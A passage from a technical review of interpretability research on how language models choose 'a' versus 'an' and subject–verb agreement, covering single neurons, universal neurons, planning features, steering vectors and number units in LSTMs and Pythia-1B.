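Congruence leaves out the activation $n$, so a neuron can have a high congruence with a token and still contribute little to it. The token with the highest congruence also doesn't always describe a neuron well. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 has the highest congruence with " though" of any neuron, but it also promotes " however", and its activation was a much poorer guide to when the model would predict " though". Miller and Neo then searched for pairs in which the neuron and the token are each other's best match, and ranked them by how far each match was ahead of the runner-up. In the top five pairs, the neuron's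 activation correlated strongly with the prediction of its token. Five pairs selected this way are too few to show how common such pairs are.

Neurons like this one are probably uncommon. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measure the kurtosis of a neuron's dot products with the whole vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme values and the rest are close to average. Among neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept, the median neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2 and 95% in OLMo, both 7-billion-parameter models. Most neurons aren't concentrated on a few tokens in this way, which Avrahamy and colleagues attribute to a mixture of concepts.

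Their method splits a neuron's weight vector into several directions that each have high kurtosis. They tested each direction by having a language model describe it and write examples that fit the description. A direction passed if its examples activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. In two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, compared with between 33% and 49% of features from sparse autoencoders. On Gemma, a simpler method that repeatedly took the top tokens of a weight vector did no better than chance. A short list of promoted tokens may therefore describe neuron 892 well but a typical neuron poorly.

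### Ten million tokens

To see whether the neuron mattered outside the fruit prompts, Miller and Neo ran GPT-2 Large on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. They grouped the positions by the neuron's activation and calculated how often " an" was the top prediction in each group. This proportion rose somewhat unevenly with the activation, and above an activation of 10 the model almost always predicted " an".

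The word " an" occurred about 12,000 times in this text, but the model made it the top prediction only about 1,500 times. Even if all those predictions were correct, they would cover just one eighth of the occurrences. This fraction doesn't measure how well the model chooses between "a" and "an". To be the top prediction, " an" has to be more probable than every other token, and in many places where a writer used it, "the" or a quite different word was just as plausible.

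The data support the claim that the model tends to predict " an" when neuron 892 is very active. They are weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron whenever it predicts " an". Some other neurons also have fairly high congruence with the token, and Miller and Neo suggest that the model may rely on them in other contexts. The model predicts " an" at a low proportion of the positions where neuron 892 has low activation, but these could still be many cases, since most of the ten million positions presumably have low activation.

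This larger test was also purely observational. The patching result comes from one pair of prompts, and a neuron's effect can vary between prompts. For example, *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) reports a neuron in layer 7 of GPT-2 that affects the token " to". Setting its output to zero lowered the logit of " to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening", although "to" naturally follows both. The hackathon judges seem to have had similar doubts about neuron 892, since they gave the project an average of 4.4 for mechanistic interpretability and only 2.8 for generality.

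The neuron also has high congruence with " An" and "An", and a lower but still notable congruence with "an" without a space. The capitalised forms can be the same article at the start of a sentence, but "an" without a space is usually a fragment of a longer word. The neuron's output may therefore reflect similar spelling as much as a shared grammatical function. These extra tokens probably had little effect on the correlation with " an", because the capitalised forms are much rarer.

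### Predicting "an" and detecting it

The hackathon entry said the neuron "encodes for" the word "an". Neel objected that this sounds like a neuron that is active *on* the word, when the more interesting finding was that it predicts the word. GPT-2 also has components that are active on "an". Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features and neurons of language models, lists several sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small whose labels mention "an". Language models wrote these labels, so the features are only illustrations here.

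| Component | Where it is active | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 892, layer 31, GPT-2 Large | Just before " an" | " an", " An", "An" |
| Feature 4596, input to layer 1, GPT-2 Small | On "an" (by its label) | "esthetic", "omal", "ormal" |
| Feature 17252, input to layer 0, GPT-2 Small | On "an" (by its label) | " an", "An", " An" |

Feature 4596 promotes fragments that can follow "an" in words such as "anesthetic". Another feature, labelled as responding to both articles, promotes " nutshell" and " hurry", presumably because of the phrases "in a nutshell" and "in a hurry". Neither feature promotes tokens similar to those neuron 892 promotes.

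Feature 17252 detects the token " an", but its list of promoted tokens alone would suggest that it predicts "an". The feature is at the very start of the network, where the residual stream contains little besides the current token's embedding, so any direction that detects " an" there has to resemble that embedding. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its unembedding, so the direction also has a high dot product with the vector for " an". Congruence is therefore good evidence of prediction only when combined with data on where the component is active. Such data exist for neuron 892, which activates most strongly on tokens that come just before " an".

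The labels aren't a reliable source of this information. For example, a Neuronpedia feature labeled "the indefinite article 'an.'" has no known activations and a frequency of 0.000%. The tokens it promotes most are " acronym", " statistical" and " initials".

### Neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron in one trained model could be an accident of that model's random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in those starting weights. For each neuron $i$ in one version, they found the neuron in each other version whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation with a randomly mixed version of the other model's neurons:

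$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$$

Here $M$ is the set of other versions, $\rho$ is a correlation with an actual neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ is a correlation with a random mixture. A neuron counted as universal if its $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1%) exceeded this threshold, as did about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

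The universal neurons include both detectors and predictors. The most common type, which Gurnee and colleagues call unigram neurons, is active when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. These are mostly in the first two layers. Some respond differently depending on whether the token is a separate word ("an"), the beginning of a word ("anagram") or the middle of one ("Gigantism"). Prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a small set of related tokens, become common in the second half of the network. One raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of such sets, become more common close to the output.

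These patterns were much the same in all five versions of GPT-2 Medium and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neuron 892 fits them well, since it promotes a few similar tokens from a late layer. But Gurnee and colleagues did not study GPT-2 Large, so it is unclear whether retraining that model would produce another neuron for " an".

Gurnee and colleagues also found that several neurons often promote the same set of tokens while others suppress it. The neurons that suppress years are most active when the next token is a year. They propose that many such neurons, each with its own errors, combine into a better estimate than any one of them alone. If the same is true of articles, neuron 892 is the most visible member of a group, and the other neurons congruent with " an" are also part of the mechanism.

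Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five versions of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons grew from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the non-universal neurons to zero changed them very little. This is surprising because about 94% of the neurons are non-universal, and I would want to see the result replicated before concluding that the model barely uses them.

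### What activates the neuron

Miller and Neo also compared the residual stream with the neuron's input weights. The match began to grow around layer 16, and no single layer was responsible for most of it. The input weights have a high dot product with the vector for " an", though lower than that of the output weights. So the neuron activates partly because earlier layers have already moved the residual stream towards " an", and it then moves the stream further in that direction. They describe it as at least partly a "signal boosting" neuron. It needs no information about "apple" or vowels as long as earlier components have used that information.

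Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for some of those earlier components. They call a neuron a next-token neuron if its output weights match one token especially well. They chose the 40 neurons with the highest congruence in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they searched 10,000 texts from the Pile and collected the 20 that activated it most strongly. They then took the dot product of every earlier attention head's output with the neuron's input weights, and counted a head as active on a text if this score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

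Some heads activate a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". Different heads can also activate the same neuron for different uses of a word. The neuron for "number" receives input from one head in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases such as "passport number".

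Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict, from the description alone, whether the head would be active on new texts. The predictions scored 0.575 on average, and random guessing would score about 0.5, so most of the descriptions were not very informative. Ablating a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on texts where the head had been active, and this difference was statistically significant in all three GPT-2 sizes they tested. The changes were small, possibly because other heads have the same effect or compensate for the ablated one. The head scores also measure only a head's direct input to the neuron, not its effects through other components.

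For "as" and "number", the text that a head has to recognise is already in the context. Miller and Neo's prompt also contains the noun it needs, because "apple" appears in "apple tree" and an attention head can copy it to "picked". "For lunch she ate" doesn't contain the upcoming noun, so the model has to predict one before any signal for " an" can reach a neuron like 892.

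## How a model chooses the article before writing the noun

After "Someone who handles financial records is", a natural continuation is "an accountant". The prompt doesn't contain the noun, so it is not obvious what makes the model write "an".

### Four possible explanations

A model may simply write "a" whenever it needs an indefinite article, rather than choosing between "a" and "an". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen tested models on 458 nouns and professions, 353 of which take "a". A model that always wrote "a" would therefore be right 77% of the time.

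A model could also associate the context directly with "an". Phrases such as "financial records" often come shortly before "an accountant" or "an auditor", so training could link them to "an" without the model representing a profession. Alternatively, the model could represent "accountant" with a vector that happens to point partly towards the unembedding vector of "an", which would make both words more probable together.

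Or the model could treat "an accountant" as a single word of two or more tokens. It would then write "an" the way it writes the first piece of "upholds", without choosing an article to fit a separate noun.

The remaining explanation is planning. The model represents "accountant" before writing any of it, and this representation activates other components that promote "an" because "an" is the form that fits. (Strictly, the article has to fit the next word, which may be an adjective, as in "a good accountant".)

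The default can never produce "an". The other three explanations are all consistent with the output "an accountant", so researchers have to change something inside the model to tell them apart.

### Two conditions for planning

Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model given $n$ input tokens engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions. For forward planning, the representation must cause the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$. For backward planning, the same representation must cause the model to output a context that licenses $t$, meaning one that $t$ fits. For "an accountant", $k$ is 2 and the context is the word "an".

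A model can meet the forward condition without the backward one. After "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital.

Earlier researchers had often treated a probe's ability to read a future word from the activations as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with short stories in which the model's next sentence had to introduce an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to that other animal less than 10% of the time. The stories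 also gave little reason to plan for a particular animal, since the words before it, such as "a small, curious", fit many other animals as well as they fit a fox.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar causal definition, but requires the early representation to influence every token leading up to the planned one. For articles, the two definitions are equivalent because the only such token is the article itself.

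### The route from "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, a family of open models, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because without one the models did not recognise the task. They then used transcoders to trace which features at the prompt's final "is" affected the choice of article.

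In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active at "is", before the model has written any part of the word. They activate features that promote the word, including some that raise the logit of "acc". These in turn activate features labelled *say "an"*, which raise the logit of "an" much as neuron 892 does in GPT-2 Large. The "accountant" features appear to represent the word wherever it is relevant, not only in planning. They count as a plan here because they are active early and affect the word that comes before "accountant".

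All five models got more than 80% of the cases that call for "a" right (a recall above 0.8). The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", as the frequency default predicts, so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and exceeded 0.8 only at 14B.

The smaller models could usually predict the intended noun when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article. Accuracy was generally above 60%, and the larger models exceeded 80%. The article is a hint, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the models could predict the noun without it. At "is", the two smallest models had hardly any active features for the coming noun. The 4B and 8B models had many when they went on to write "an" correctly and far fewer when they wrongly chose "a". Larger models therefore seem to choose the article better partly because they represent the noun one step sooner. A lack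 of noun features cannot explain the 14B model's remaining mistakes, because many were active even when it chose the wrong article.

### Removing and amplifying the noun

To test whether the planning features matter, Hanna and Ameisen selected them automatically. They counted a feature if it was active at the final "is" and either it promoted the intended noun (or the noun's beginning) or the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero in examples the model had got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong.

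Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article only when that article was "an". Multiplying the features sharply raised the probability of "an", including in the 4B and 8B models, while multiplying random features did not. Multiplying the original features had almost no effect when the correct article was "a".

The frequency default helps explain why nearly all the effect falls on "an". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit of "a" is 2 higher than the logit of "an" before the noun has any influence. "Accountant" then adds 4 to the logit of "an", and "biologist" adds 1 to the logit of "a".

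| Invented example | "accountant" | "biologist" |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before the noun has any influence | "a" by 2 | "a" by 2 |
| Lead with the noun's features active | "an" by 2 | "a" by 3 |
| Lead with the noun's features at zero | "a" by 2 | "a" by 2 |

Zeroing the features changes the article from "an" to "a" before "accountant" but leaves "a" unchanged before "biologist". On this account, the model needs a plan only to override its default, "a". These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the model chooses "a", which may not require any information about the noun.

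The graphs of feature connections show a similar asymmetry. When the 14B model chose "an" correctly, a larger share of the total influence on its output passed through the planning features than when it failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The share was never large, probably because many other features only detect that an article is due and promote both forms.

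### Direct association and stored phrases

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features raise the logit of "an" directly, through their output vectors, or indirectly, through later features such as *say "an"*. They repeated both interventions while freezing every other feature at its original value, so that later features could not respond. Zeroing the planning features now did less harm, and multiplying them made the model worse as often as it made it better. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later features.

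This is good evidence against the version of direct association in which the noun's own vector promotes "an". There could still be a separate link from "financial records" to "an" that bypasses the noun. The interventions show that the noun's features matter, but only a modest share of the influence passes through them.

In another test, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features while the models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen take this as further evidence that the features do not promote articles directly. It also suggests that a representation of "accountant" may help to select "an" only where the sentence already needs an article, which is not the case in many parts of a story.

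To test the idea that "an accountant" is a stored phrase, Hanna and Ameisen used a task where the answer, such as "is 1 dog left", is much less likely to be stored as a single unit. The model reads "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there" and has to write "is" or "are" before the number, so the verb must agree with something the model has not yet written. Even so, features for "1" were active early and activated features that promote "is", and changing them affected the verb in the "is" examples.

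This is an argument by analogy, and "an accountant" could still be a stored phrase even if "is 1 dog" is not. The article task gives more direct evidence. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30–40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". Storing "an accountant" as a unit would not explain why a model writes "accountant" after "a".

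The small models made a similar mistake with verbs. They could do the subtraction but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". But when the larger 14B and 32B models were given the wrong verb, they often changed the number to match it, and tended to write "1" after "is" even when more animals were left.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen's third task uses the Spanish articles "el" and "la", which depend on the noun's gender. For example, after a description of a sea animal with eight tentacles, the model should write "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). The results were much weaker than in English.

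| Task | Examples | Recall of the more common form | Recall of the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | Above 0.8 in all models | "An": zero at 0.6B and 1.7B, above 0.8 only at 14B |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | High in all models | "Is": poor below 8B, perfect from 8B upwards |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | Generally high, never perfect | "La": rises with size but never exceeds 0.6 |

Zeroing or multiplying the planning features had little effect in Spanish, mainly because few such features were active. The active ones responded to the English word for the noun, such as "octopus", which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is not very good at Spanish.

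A small experiment in Chinese, which Qwen models handle well, supports this. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the choice depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed one sentence's planning features and added another's. The measure word changed to match the added noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52.2% in the largest. Freezing the later features roughly halved the effect, so direct association seems to play a larger part here than with "an". This may be because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a noun's features may already promote them.

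### Steering the answer to a question

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, so few models have them. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. They added a steering vector to the residual stream at one position near the end of a question and then let the model answer.

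They chose 20 nouns and paired each one that takes "an" with a similar one that takes "a", such as "eye" with "heart". For each noun, 13 questions that strongly suggested it as the answer served to calculate the vector, and 5 more served as tests. Each pair also had 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale". To steer from "eye" to "heart", they used

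$$s_{\text{eye} \to \text{heart}} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}})$$

where $\bar{x}_{\text{heart}}$ is the average activation over the training questions for "heart" at a given layer and position. For each model they reported the layer and position where steering worked best.

In all 23 models, steering towards the other noun changed the articles in the expected direction. When the target was "heart", for example, "a" became more frequent and "an" less frequent. On suggestive questions, however, steering produced the target noun far less often than questions that suggested that noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models.

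A steering vector is less specific than a feature for "accountant". It contains everything that distinguishes questions about hearts from questions about eyes, so if those topics had direct links to "a" and "an", the vector would change the article even if the model had not planned the noun. Maar and colleagues studied this problem, which they describe as telling planning from improvisation, in a smaller experiment on Gemma3-27B with 80 questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer was 1 for half of the questions and 3 for the rest.

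Without steering, the model chose the right verb in at least 97.5% of cases. On questions whose answer was 3, steering towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to "1" in 9.0%. For the question about keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. Supplying "is" directly never led the model to write "1", as it should have if steering had affected only the verb. The vector therefore seems to have changed the planned answer for at least some questions.

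Steering in the opposite direction gives much weaker evidence of planning. On questions whose answer was 1, it changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. If the vector had installed a plan for "3", the model should have written "3" at least a few times. Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems fair. Their control result also differed from Hanna and Ameisen's, since the larger Qwen-3 models tended to write "1" after an incorrect "is" and Gemma3-27B did not.

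### "An hour" and "a university"

"Accountant" and "eye" start with both a vowel letter and a vowel sound, so these experiments can't show which of the two determines the article. Words like "hour" and "university" separate them, because "hour" starts with a consonant letter but a vowel sound, and "university" starts with a vowel letter but a consonant sound. Kim and Lee used such words to test the embeddings of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B.

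Kim and Lee trained a linear probe only on words whose first letter indicates the right article, such as "apple" and "banana", and then tested it on the exceptions. The probe classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen (missing "heir" and "honors") and 49 of 50 in Gemma. A probe that had only learned to recognise vowel letters would have got every exception wrong. When they removed the probe's direction $d$ from the embeddings, a second probe did no better than chance, so the embeddings appear to hold the information about which article a word takes along a single direction.

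To find out whether the models use $d$, Kim and Lee invented new tokens. They drew 500 random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real word embeddings, removed the part of each along $d$ to get $\tilde{z}$, and put back a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$z(\alpha) = \tilde{z} + \alpha d$$

The models then had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." that ended in the invented token. Raising $\alpha$ from the average for words that take "a" to the average for words that take "an" shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". No training text contained these tokens, so the models could not have memorised their articles.

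In the translation task, the word is already in the prompt, but for ordinary text Kim and Lee had to find the direction that corresponds to $d$ at the position where the model predicts the article. They trained a linear map, $F_\ell(h) = W_\ell h + b_\ell$, from the residual stream at that position to the final residual stream one position later, where the model predicts the word after the article. In the late layers, the actual word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. They constrained $W_\ell$ to be orthogonal, so its transpose is its inverse, and $W_\ell^\top d$ is the corresponding direction at the earlier position.

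Kim and Lee set the activations along this direction to the average for the opposite article. Doing this in each model's most effective layer changed the article in roughly 84–90% of cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, a far larger model, it changed "a" to "an" in 79.7% of cases and "an" to "a" in 92.5%. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions barely affected "a", but zeroing a noun that starts with a consonant sound only removes evidence for "a", whereas Kim and Lee's change adds evidence for "an".

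These results rule out a simple rule based on the first letter. It is less clear whether the models represent *sound*, because Kim and Lee did not use pronunciations to label their words. They labelled each token by the article that came before it in at least 95% of its occurrences after "a" or "an" in a sample of Wikipedia. "Hour" counts as vowel-initial because people write "an hour". A model trained on similar text could learn this without any information about pronunciation, so $d$ might represent "takes 'an'" rather than "starts with a vowel sound".

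Another of Kim and Lee's experiments points towards this narrower reading. They asked the models directly whether the invented nouns began with a vowel sound. Changing $\alpha$ had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers, although it had strongly affected the choice of article.

Models have some knowledge of pronunciation. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained probes to determine whether two words rhyme, using rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ. Probes on the best layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B were about 81% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Putting slashes between the letters, which makes the model process them separately, raised the best result for Llama-3.1-8B from 79.8% to 85.1%. Liao and Shi conclude that ordinary tokens are often too coarse to represent rhymes well. They did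 not study articles, so it is still unknown whether models use this knowledge to choose "an".

A better test of sound would use a word the model had never seen after an article, with a misleading first letter but a pronunciation the model could work out. Kim and Lee's invented tokens can't be used for this because they have no spelling and Kim and Lee set their positions along $d$ by hand.

### How large a model has to be

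Hanna and Ameisen found reliable planning only at 14B parameters, while Maar and colleagues report it in models from 1B upwards. The difference is smaller than it looks, because they used different criteria. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "an" was the model's top prediction. Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changed how often "an" appeared, which can happen even if the model still usually predicts "a".

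Maar and colleagues also tested small models under easier conditions. They kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models had answered correctly, and their prompts included one example with "a" and one with "an". Kim and Lee, whose main models have 1 to 3 billion weights, used only sentences where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. The link from noun to article may therefore exist in quite small models, and larger models may activate the noun early enough in more contexts. Hanna and Ameisen, like Maar and colleagues, find stronger evidence for planning in larger models.

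Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives the correct "an" from the training text when it predicts the noun, so the mistake does not make that prediction harder.

The two papers disagree more about what counts as "planning" when the planned word is further away. Both studied rhyming couplets, in which the rhyme should influence the whole second line. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and had each model rewrite the last word of the second. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. They count this as backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 towards a different rhyme. The larger models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. By their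 definition, this is forward planning without clear backward planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The others kept relying on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line, so they may not have needed to store a plan at the line break. A model can't do the same in the accountant example, because the prompt doesn't contain the word "accountant".

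## How grammatical number travels from subject to verb

When a model must produce either "is" or "are", the subject that determines the correct form is usually already in the text. The difficulty is keeping the subject's number available until the verb, without interference from other nouns. Researchers first looked for a mechanism that does this in LSTMs, a type of network common in language modelling before transformers.

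### Number units in an LSTM

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and passes a memory from each word to the next. It has no attention heads, so it can't look back at the subject when it reaches the verb. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether such a network could learn agreement. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off before the verb, and trained a small LSTM on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

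The network was wrong in only 0.83% of the test cases. But networks given only the nouns in each sentence were wrong in just 4.2–4.5%, because most verbs come soon after their subjects, with no other noun in between. Sentences with attractors were more informative. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network was wrong in 5–7% of cases and the noun-only networks in 40–46%. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was still only 17.6%.

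The network relied heavily on small grammatical words to work out the structure of a sentence. In sentences with one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% without such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

Networks trained only to predict the next word did much worse. On the harder sentences, a large language model of the time made more than five times as many mistakes as the network trained specifically on number. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone does not teach a network enough about agreement, but later results contradicted this. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM trained only to predict words in Wikipedia text. It chose the right verb form in 93.9% of sentences from a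 version of the same test.

This LSTM has two layers of 650 units each. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and tested agreement again. Zeroing a unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences for only two units. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular.

| Sentences | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
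|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy greets" | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| "The boys near the car kindly greet" | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
| "The boy near the cars kindly greets" | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | Little change |

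("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.)

The two units keep the number in memory by controlling what can overwrite it. The content $C_t$ of a unit after word $t$ is

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t$$

Here $\tilde{C}_t$ is new content from the current word, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. At "boys", the plural unit has a low $f_t$, which clears the old content, and a high $i_t$, which writes "plural" to the cell. Over the words "near the car", $f_t$ stays close to 1 and $i_t$ drops towards 0, so $C_t$ hardly changes and the singular "car" cannot overwrite the plural from "boys". The unit's output weights then favour plural verb forms over singular ones.

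The gates have to open and close at the right words, which requires some information about sentence structure. Lakretz and colleagues found a separate unit, 1150, that is strongly connected to the two number units. The follow-up paper *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) explains that this unit's activity followed the link between the main subject and its verb in various constructions. This is good evidence that the LSTM used more than word order to decide how long to store the number.

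Other units also encoded number, but they tracked the most recent noun. They are enough to predict the verb in "The boy greets", which explains why ablating a single unit did no harm there. In "The boys near the car greet", they favour the wrong verb, "greets", because the most recent noun is "car".

### Adjacent and distant subjects in transformers

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for a similar division in transformers. They tested five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. For each prompt, they replaced the value of a single unit with the value it would have had if the subject's number had been different. With $y$ as the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, the effect of unit $z$ is

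$$\text{effect}(z) = \frac{y_{\text{patched } z}}{y} - 1$$

An effect of 0 means the unit made no difference, and an effect of 1 means the patch doubled the odds of the wrong form. Finlayson and colleagues call these units neurons, but each layer of GPT-2 Medium has only 1,024 of them, the width of the residual stream, so they are not the MLP neurons that later studies count.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the results depended on whether anything separated the subject from the verb. In sentences like "The athlete confuses", the effects of the most influential units kept growing until the last layers. When even one adverb came between the subject and the verb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero by the end. Finlayson and colleagues interpret these patterns as evidence of two mechanisms, one for subjects next to the verb and one for subjects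 separated from it. XLNet, whose training includes many reorderings of each sentence, showed roughly the same pattern for every construction.

The two curves may differ simply because the number information is at different positions, rather than because the model processes it in two ways. When the verb comes directly after the subject, the model predicts it at the subject's own position, where the number is already present and can influence the output in any layer. When other words intervene, an attention head has to copy the number to a later position, and after that, changes at the subject can no longer affect the verb.

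In GPT-2 Medium, similar constructions shared more of their most influential units than dissimilar ones did, and the overlap was greatest in layer 21 of 24. But the attention heads showed no consistent pattern, so the experiments did not reveal how number moves from the subject to the verb.

### Detectors, a head and readout neurons in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues traced how grammatical number travels from subject to verb in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0 to 15. To find the components involved, they used sentence openings such as "The guard near the doctors", built from 16 subject nouns and six prepositions. The model had to rank "is", "was" or "has" higher after singular subjects and "are", "were" or "have" higher after plural ones.

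The ten neurons at the subject are in layers 1 to 12. Yao and colleagues measured their activations on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words of other kinds. One neuron in layer 9 had an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on the other words. The other nine behaved similarly. They detect plurals, and their activations don't distinguish singular nouns from verbs or adverbs.

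Yao and colleagues call these ten neurons amplifiers because each adds to a plural signal that is already present. That signal probably comes from earlier in the model. "Guard" and "guards" are different tokens, so their embeddings can already differ in number, and the researchers suspect that the first layer's MLP also contributes.

Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) then copies the subject's grammatical number to the position where the model predicts the verb. A single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output carries nearly all of this signal. Swapping only that direction between the members of a minimal pair gave a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head. Swapping the other 255 dimensions had a small opposite effect (−3%), which explains why the single direction scores slightly higher than the whole head.

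The remaining eight neurons are in layers 14 and 15, at the position where the model predicts the verb. Three of them favour the correct verb form. One has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it raises the logits of "are", "were" and "have" while lowering those of "is", "was" and "has". The other two are active after singular subjects, and the stronger of these has the opposite effect on the same verbs.

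The other five neurons weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form. Ablating any one strengthens that preference by 3–7%, and ablating all five strengthens it by about 25%. They resemble the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, some of which are most active when the tokens they suppress are about to appear. The purpose of such neurons is unclear, though they may keep the model from becoming too confident.

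### Calculating necessity and sufficiency

Yao and colleagues score the circuit by how much it changes the agreement gap, the average logit difference between the two verb forms. The table also gives each gap as odds.

| Condition | Agreement gap | Typical odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model, original sentence | +3.48 | 32 to 1 for the original verb form |
| Circuit set to its average | +0.76 | 2 to 1 for the original verb form |
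| Circuit's values taken from the other sentence | −2.29 | 10 to 1 for the other verb form |
| Intact model, other sentence | −3.48 | 32 to 1 for the other verb form |

Ablating the circuit removes 2.72 of the original gap, so its necessity is

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = \frac{2.72}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

For sufficiency, changing the subject moves the gap from +3.48 to −3.48, a distance of 6.96, and swapping the circuit's values moves it 5.77:

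$$\text{Suff} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} \approx 83\%$$

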